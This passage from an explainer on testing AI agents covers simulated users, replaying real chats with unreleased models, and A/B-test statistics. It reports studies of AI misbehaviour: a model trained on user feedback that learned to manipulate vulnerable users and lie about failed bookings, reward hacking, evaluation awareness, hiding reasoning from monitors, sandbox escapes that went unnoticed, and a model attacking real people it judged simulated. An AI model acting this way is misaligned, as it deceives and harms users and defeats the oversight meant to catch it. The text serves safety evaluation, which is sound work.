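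Language models rated the experience with the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. The automatic check's results also differed from people's judgments. Participants judged that 71% of the conversations that failed the check were successful, and that a third of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either can be wrong, because a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right record, and the check doesn't measure whether the customer understood the outcome.

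The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers kept only the human conversations that passed a screening by GPT-5. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening could have removed some of the confused or half-hearted customers that a live service has to handle.

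### Participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether a simulator fits some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers first ran all 115 shop tasks with different simulated customers. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed its simulator between two tests could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

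On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of conversations with GPT-4o as the customer. The results with people varied by group:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
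| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The last column averages the gaps at six levels of task difficulty, ignoring their direction. The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, though the second group had only 22 people.

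The dialect difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But participants reported their own dialect, and the researchers chose White speakers for one group and Black speakers for the other, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The differences in success rate between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

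Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40%. For the human failures, the figures were 24% and 62%. Real customers misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. A developer who saw only simulated failures would fix the agent's own mistakes but might not notice that it handles confused customers badly.

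### Whether simulation flatters the agent

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that agents tend to do better with them than with people. They differ on how large and consistent this advantage is. It reached 14 points in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Seshadri and colleagues found a gap of 4.8 points for American participants overall, with whom agents had a success rate of 45.2%. The simulated rate came from only 90 conversations, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

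Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation understated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks. The agent never succeeded on these with simulated customers, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with human participants was only 39.0%.

How the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of this pattern. They sorted tasks by the agent's success in five simulated runs, then used the same runs for the comparison with real people. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, so the bottom group will tend to contain tasks that are easier than they appear, and the top group will likewise tend to contain harder ones. Comparing real people with a new set of simulated runs on these tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

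The studies also used different agents and tasks, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that simulation usually overstates how well an agent performs, by an amount that depends on the simulator, the task and the customer. Because the bias varies, it may not cancel out when a developer compares two versions of an agent. For example, a version that asks clearer questions might help confused people a great deal but make no difference to a simulated customer who was never confused.

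### Attempts to build better simulated users

Telling a model to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for real people, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

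Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated customer to be less polite. Its results then moved closer to those of Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Standard American English speakers. When they gave it a local name and city instead, the match improved for India and worsened for Kenya.

Retraining a model can make its simulated users more realistic when changing the prompt does not. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found that a simulated search user wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. The researchers tried several prompts, including examples of real messages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones until retraining the model closed the gap.

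Other researchers train a user model from the start on the human side of recorded conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict how an agent's surroundings will respond, describes one project that did this by reversing the roles in 384,000 conversations. Zhou and colleagues tested the resulting model, UserLM, and three other specialised models. The four scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with the four models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

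Training on human messages looks more useful when the aim is to improve an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant against different simulated users. They then asked 283 people to write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two of the assistants side by side.

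One copy of the assistant trained with an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. Its score in conversations with that model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time. Another copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, and people preferred that copy to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time. On a separate benchmark, enlarging the simulator trained on human messages brought a significant gain, but using a larger ordinary model to play the user did not.

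The first copy's 20-point improvement therefore did almost nothing for real people. Testing it with an unfamiliar simulator gave some warning of this. With the simulator trained on human messages, the first copy scored 72.9 and the second scored 82.5. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested their own user model in a similar way. Agents trained with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 did. But the simulated users may share faults that only real people would reveal. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between real users and all 24 simulators as a group, across coding and writing. Pairing simulators with complementary behaviour reduced these differences somewhat.

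In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the measures that researchers use to judge simulators. They planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work, favouring one agent or pursuing the wrong goal, and checked whether each measure's score fell. An adapted version of the User-Sim Index detected none of the faults. Three other sets of measures each detected five or six, and the team's own set detected all ten. Their set had an advantage because they designed it after finding these gaps in the others. A set also got credit for detecting a fault if any one of its measures did, and the adapted index had only one measure.

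The same researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, games, designs and other projects. They used each simulator's reactions to rank nine agents. The most accurate ranking put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did, a share similar to Spotify's best offline estimate. The simulator with the highest overall score ordered only 26 pairs correctly, and MIMESIS came last in both overall score and ranking accuracy.

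Simulated users also knew too much about programming. In one session, a real user complained that a program was "just like not updating". In the simulated version, the user identified a mistake in the code and told the agent how to fix it. An agent that needs this help would look better in simulation than with most customers. Cursor trains its coding model on real users partly because programmers are hard to simulate.

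### Finding harmful behaviour without exposing anyone

A simulator can show that a failure is possible even if it gets the failure rate wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator to study a kind of training that could have harmed real people. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, to win approval from simulated users. In each round, the model replied to these users, other language models judged how the users would rate the replies, and training made well-rated replies more likely. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

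The model began with mostly acceptable behaviour and learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated the reply well.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mixed population. Some users had descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it supported a harmful wish. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when these exploitable users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their descriptions and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate replies.

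Ordinary tests would easily miss this. If 2% of users are exploitable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% exploitable users.

Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples, which made up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this filtering, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

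No real person received these replies. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with people, citing cost and possible ethical problems. Because they wrote the vulnerable users' traits and reactions themselves, the experiment shows what this training can do if such users exist, but not how many real people would respond the same way.

Two later failures, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and the farewells of Meta's assistant, match part of the result. Both were general behaviors, so they don't show that a live model has learned to single out vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from the same period in which training on human evaluators' ratings taught models to convince the evaluators that wrong answers were right.

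### Claims that need real people

Only data from real people can show how many are vulnerable to a manipulative reply. Williams and colleagues set the share at 2% for their simulated users, but the real share might be 0.1% or 10%, and it could differ between a coding agent and a companion chatbot. Reviewers could roughly estimate how many people might be at risk by looking for signs of dependence in ordinary past conversations. This would expose nobody to a manipulative model, but it wouldn't show how those people would react to one.

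These simulations are also too short to capture slow changes in behaviour. The conversations in the main experiments by Williams and colleagues lasted one or two exchanges, and those that Suh and colleagues used for training had at most five. A person may come to rely on an assistant over months, or check its answers less often after a long run of good ones. A developer could simulate a user who becomes more dependent each week, but would have to guess how quickly the dependence grows.

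Simulations miss unforeseen reactions for a similar reason. A simulated user can only draw on its instructions and on the conversations in its training data, which record how people responded to earlier systems. The simulator that worked best for Suh and colleagues was trained on conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Those conversations don't show how people respond to an agent that can work alone for a day.

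Studies with recruited participants fill only part of this gap. The people who played Mei Davis weren't in debt and had no bottle to return. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This tests the simulator on tasks the developer has already thought of. People with real problems will also use the agent for things no task describes, which the developer can learn about only from live use.

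## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

In *deployment simulation*, a developer takes recorded conversations, removes one of the old assistant's replies from each, has an unreleased model write a new reply, and checks that reply for failures. The user's messages are real, so the method needs no simulated user. OpenAI published its version in June 2026 and compared the method's forecasts with the behaviour of released models.

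### Five steps

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out the method as follows:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives a *prefix*, and deletes everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
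3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer fixes the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and measures the share of new replies that fail. That share is the forecast for live use.
5. If the developer releases the model, the same graders check its real replies, and the developer compares the two rates.

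The third step matters because a new model can fail in new ways. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search, a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using older conversations and found that the audit would have revealed the problem. This evidence is limited because it covers only one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

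### How replay differs from off-policy evaluation

Replay discards each recorded reply and generates the one the new model would give, whereas off-policy evaluation keeps the recorded replies and reweights the users' reactions to them. For the assistant that could ask a clarifying question first, off-policy evaluation of 1,000 logged sessions had an effective sample size of only 155. Replaying the same 1,000 requests would produce about 800 clarifying questions from the new version. Every reply would count equally, with no importance weights, and the two versions' replies would not need to overlap.

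However, researchers cannot tell from the log how users would have reacted to those 800 questions. A grader can check whether a reply invents a search result, but not whether the user would have solved the problem or given up. Replay is therefore suited to finding failures that are visible in the reply.

Write g(h,a) = 1 if the grader finds a given failure in reply a to prefix h, and 0 if not. For a candidate X and a current model Y, the real and simulated failure rates are

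real rate = E[g(h,a)], with h from conversations with X and a from X

simulated rate = E[g(h,a)], with h from conversations with Y and a from X

The only difference is the source of the prefixes. If X gradually leads users to rely on it, its later conversations will contain signs of that reliance that are missing from conversations with Y. The researchers simulated only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Longer simulations would also need simulated users, who tend to be too cooperative.

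### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI's researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. No category specifically covers flattery, the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so detecting a similar update would depend largely on the audit for new failures.

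The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 it registered revised forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team could not have adjusted the revised forecasts to fit the results, but those forecasts came too late to inform the release.

The researchers compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine of the harmful-content categories. Over three releases, there were 27 changes in the rates for these categories, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 larger changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Of all 27 changes, deployment simulation predicted 20 and Challenging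 Prompts predicted 16.

The two methods differed on five of the 13 large changes, and deployment simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremist content, on which every model had a failure rate of 0% in Challenging Prompts, so that test could not predict any change. Extremist content was so rare that a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain only a handful of cases, so some of the measured changes may be due to chance. Excluding extremist content, deployment simulation was right on nine of the 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on seven.

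Predicting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
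| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. The rate of lying about tools tripled, as forecast. Calculator hacking also tripled, but its forecast was 21 times too low and implied that the problem had almost disappeared.

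Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast of no change could also correlate well with the outcome, as in Adyen's payment tests. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The researchers had expected the simulation to beat that assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support their hypothesis. While analysing the data, they found they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this error removed the simulation's apparent average advantage, which had been small enough to be due to chance.

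The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know before release which rates will change this much, so it is more useful to know how often forecasts of large changes are right. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of them had the right direction. In the other three categories (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a fall but the real rate rose, so the errors would have given false reassurance.

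Running the old model through the same simulator can expose some of these errors. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 in simulation but 56.0 in real use, so almost all of the apparent drop from 56.0 to the new model's simulated 36.5 came from the simulator. When two simulated rates are compared, their shared bias partly cancels, which helps explain why the method predicts whether a rate will rise or fall better than it predicts the rate itself.

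These errors also affect where a company sets its entry threshold. Suppose it will accept at most 20 replies per 100,000 that encourage emotional reliance. GPT-5.4's forecast of 10.6 would pass, even with an allowance for the median error, but the real rate was 32.1. To reject the model, the company would have had to require a forecast of 10 or less, half the rate it was willing to accept.

### An unfaithful simulator or different users

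A forecast can fail because the simulator does not reproduce the product, or because people bring different requests to the new model. The researchers separated these causes by also replaying conversations from GPT-5.4 through the same model. Any difference between that simulated rate and the real one must come mainly from the simulator, since the model and the users are the same. The difference between the simulated rates from GPT-5.4's conversations and GPT-5.2's shows the effect of the prefixes.

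The simulator caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Errors from the simulator and from other sources multiply, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since corrected. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

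Changes in how people use a model still matter. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though this may be partly due to changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives). The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period and now think it might have been better to use only the latest traffic. Neither choice would help much if a new model could do something its predecessor could not, because old conversations would contain few requests for it.

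### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result affects what it does next. Replaying such a task with the original tools is often impossible because the files and services have since changed. It can also be dangerous, since the unreleased model could delete or leak data. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the test (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

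OpenAI's solution is to have another language model produce the result of each tool call. Nubank's mock tools work on the same principle, but OpenAI gives its simulator much more to work from:

- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result. This also reproduces accidents such as a service that was briefly down, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
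- **The code as it was.** The simulator has a copy of the project from the time of the conversation, in an isolated container. It can run commands there that need no network access and return the actual output.
- **Past tool calls.** A searchable collection of calls and results from other conversations shows what a given tool normally returns.
- **Read-only connections.** The simulator can look up information on network services but can't change anything.

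The researchers used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex, the company's coding agent. They had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the final part of these tasks with simulated tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated versions side by side and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A stronger judge might still notice differences, particularly as the simulator was also GPT-5.4.

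A realistic simulation can still produce the wrong failure rates, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. The simulated rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI's two June accounts do not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, so the evidence for coding agents is weaker than for chat. The tasks were also limited to those for which OpenAI had the complete code, and its employees may use an agent differently from customers.

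The recorded run becomes less useful as the new agent's choices differ more from the old one's. If the new agent opens a database that the old one never opened, the simulator has no record of what was in it and must look up or invent an answer. A more capable agent is more likely to do things the old one didn't, so the simulation may be least reliable where the agent's behavior has changed most.

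### Evaluation awareness

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Many tests contain clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A replayed conversation has few such clues because a real person wrote it for a real purpose.

The researchers measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade it.

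| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The figures for real and replayed use were similar, which is good evidence that replay adds no obvious clues that a conversation is a test. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A candidate model tested before release would continue an older model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies were not its own.

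A model can also recognise a test without writing this down. In UK AISI's tests, reported in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The table's first measure, which comes from asking the model directly, is therefore more reassuring than the other two.

Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results, while a false description worsened them. A model that wrongly guesses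 a test's purpose can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 found a strong effect in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave the model a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%. The two studies may be compatible, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

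Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. One way a developer could find out is to compare a model's conduct in replayed conversations with its conduct in recognisable tests of the same behaviour.

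Some models make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Developers should therefore not dismiss a failure in a replay on those grounds.

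### Harder-to-monitor models

Deployment simulation depends on graders that detect failures, and several of OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact if the model presents a claim as true after its reasoning indicated that the claim was false. If the model stops writing down that reasoning, the grader will miss the failure.

This is becoming more likely. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), cites the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition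 student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though the tests don't show how often they do this in ordinary use.

In another of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model refused to try in 64% of runs, which are not counted in the 45% figure. The institute also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored.

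The danger in OpenAI's method is that the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so comparing the two cannot reveal an error the graders make both times. If they miss nine in ten failures before and after release, both rates will be ten times too low, but they will agree and the forecast will look accurate. An independent check, such as people reading a sample of replies or investigating users' complaints, could expose the error.

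### Rare failures

Replay is practical on hundreds of thousands of conversations, but finding no failures in a sample that large doesn't rule out rare ones. By the rule of three, if 200,000 independent replies contain no failure of some kind, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 1.5 per 100,000. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one case, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 600,000.

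A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The developer would need 30 million replays for a 95% chance. If 100 million people each had one conversation a day with the assistant, the failure would affect about ten of them every day.

If the grader detects only half of the cases, the upper bound doubles. An unknown kind of failure is harder to find, because it may have to occur several times before an audit can identify it. When the researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that the audit would identify any kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They found none, which rules out only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. If one case had been enough to identify a new kind, the rule of three would have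 given a bound of 1 in 233,000.

The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then weighting the results to correct for this. If conversations about self-harm make up 1% of traffic but half of the sample, the developer sees 50 times as many of them with the same amount of computing. This helps only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. When a failure depends on a capability no earlier model had, the old prefixes may not include any that would trigger it. OpenAI continues to use adversarial testing for such risks.

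### Private conversations and outside checks

The method needs recent private conversations. OpenAI used only those of ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and it first automatically removed account identifiers and identifiable information. The researchers published only totals and rates. For the ChatGPT study, they also left out temporary chats, business and API traffic, and conversations with attached files. These choices protect users, but the forecasts may not apply to people who opt out, who may discuss more sensitive matters, or to conversations in which a model reads a long document, where it may fail differently.

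Outsiders can't normally obtain private conversation data, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. They had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The estimated rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, which is above chance but too low to settle a close comparison.

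*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use, even though the original conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year. But 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an estimate could still be seriously wrong. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

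Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This is expected, because a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may be measuring general quality instead of the tendency to cause serious harm, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

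A company can also bring auditors inside. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* outlined a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own oversight. They may publish the conditions and limits of their work. Auditors with access to private conversations could rerun the graders themselves, which is impossible with published rates alone.

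OpenAI said in June that it had used findings from deployment simulation to find blind spots in its older tests and to inform safeguards and release decisions, but it did not name a release that the method had delayed or changed. By December 3, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation among its regular measures, alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and adversarial audits.

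## Live A/B tests and the limits placed on them

Replaying old conversations can show what a new model would write, but not what people would do after reading it. An A/B test measures how real users respond. Because it assigns versions at random, it also avoids the bias that arose when support staff chose which requests got a clarifying question.

The estimated effect is the average outcome with the new version minus the average with the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² sessions, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. The invented assistant succeeds in 81% of sessions, so each group needs about 25,000 sessions to detect a change of one percentage point and about 2.5 million to detect a change of a tenth of a point.

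Engineers should also check the group sizes. If an even split of a million users produces groups of 505,000 and 495,000, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. One version may sometimes crash before it records the session. The users it served worst are then missing from its results, which makes it look better than it is.

### Before the first user

A company can set its threshold for starting a live test by working backwards from the harm it would accept in the first stage. Suppose it will accept at most 300 affected user-days in a three-day test on 1% of the assistant's 100 million users. The test covers 3 million user-days, so the failure rate must be at most 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes 30,000 simulated or replayed trials without a failure. But OpenAI's forecast of replies that encourage emotional reliance was three times too low, and allowing for an error of that size raises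 the requirement to 90,000 trials without a failure.

A high-confidence bound computed from logs can support this check but can't replace it, because the logs contain few examples of failures that only the new version would make. Some harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, are unacceptable even once, so the company needs a filter that blocks the action, however good the simulated results are.

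Children, people in crisis and others whom a bad reply could seriously hurt should stay on the baseline during the first stages. The company has to identify them from information recorded before users are randomly assigned and leave them out of both groups, since leaving them out of only one would make the groups differ. It will miss some. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a classifier finds 90% of them, a group of one million will still include about 2,000 vulnerable people.

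Exclusion also keeps the company from learning how the new version affects the people it most wants to protect. If it then releases the version to everyone, it exposes about 2 million of them at once. It would be safer to keep them on the baseline after the general release and first test the new version, under closer supervision, with a small group of them who have agreed to take part.

A live test should start with a small, random group of users, at a time when staff are available to respond. Many companies try a version on their own employees first. This can catch obvious faults, but employees know the product well and are not a random sample of its users.

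### Showing that harm has not risen

Small tests rarely find a significant increase in harm, even when there is one. A guardrail should therefore require evidence that the new version is not much worse. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*. If p₁ and p₀ are the measured harm rates of the new and old versions and m is the largest acceptable increase, the company proceeds only if

(p₁ − p₀) + 1.645 × standard error < m

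The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the added harm. Suppose a harm occurs in 1.00 of every 10,000 user-days under the baseline, and the company sets m at 0.10 per 10,000. After three days, the new version has caused 312 cases in 3 million user-days, or 1.04 per 10,000. That increase could easily be due to chance, but with a standard error of 0.06, the upper bound on the added harm is 0.14. This is above m, so the version can't proceed yet. A version exactly as safe as the baseline would need about six days in a test of this size for an 80% chance of passing.

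The margin m is a judgment about how much extra harm the company will risk for an improvement, so the company should choose m before seeing any results. *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes such a rule for Spotify. A change must improve at least one success metric and pass a non-inferiority test on every guardrail, and no metric may get significantly worse.

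### Checking every day

Teams want to look at the results while a test is running, but an ordinary significance test allows for only one look. Each extra look increases the probability of seeing an extreme result by chance. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). If two versions are identical, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises a false alarm about 14% of the time when the team checks five times, and about 19% when it checks ten times.

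A *sequential test* stays valid under repeated checks. One version compares two hypotheses, that harm occurs at the baseline rate and that it occurs at twice that rate. If the baseline rate would have produced m cases by now and X have occurred, the second hypothesis makes the data more probable than the first by a factor of

L = 2^X × e^(−m)

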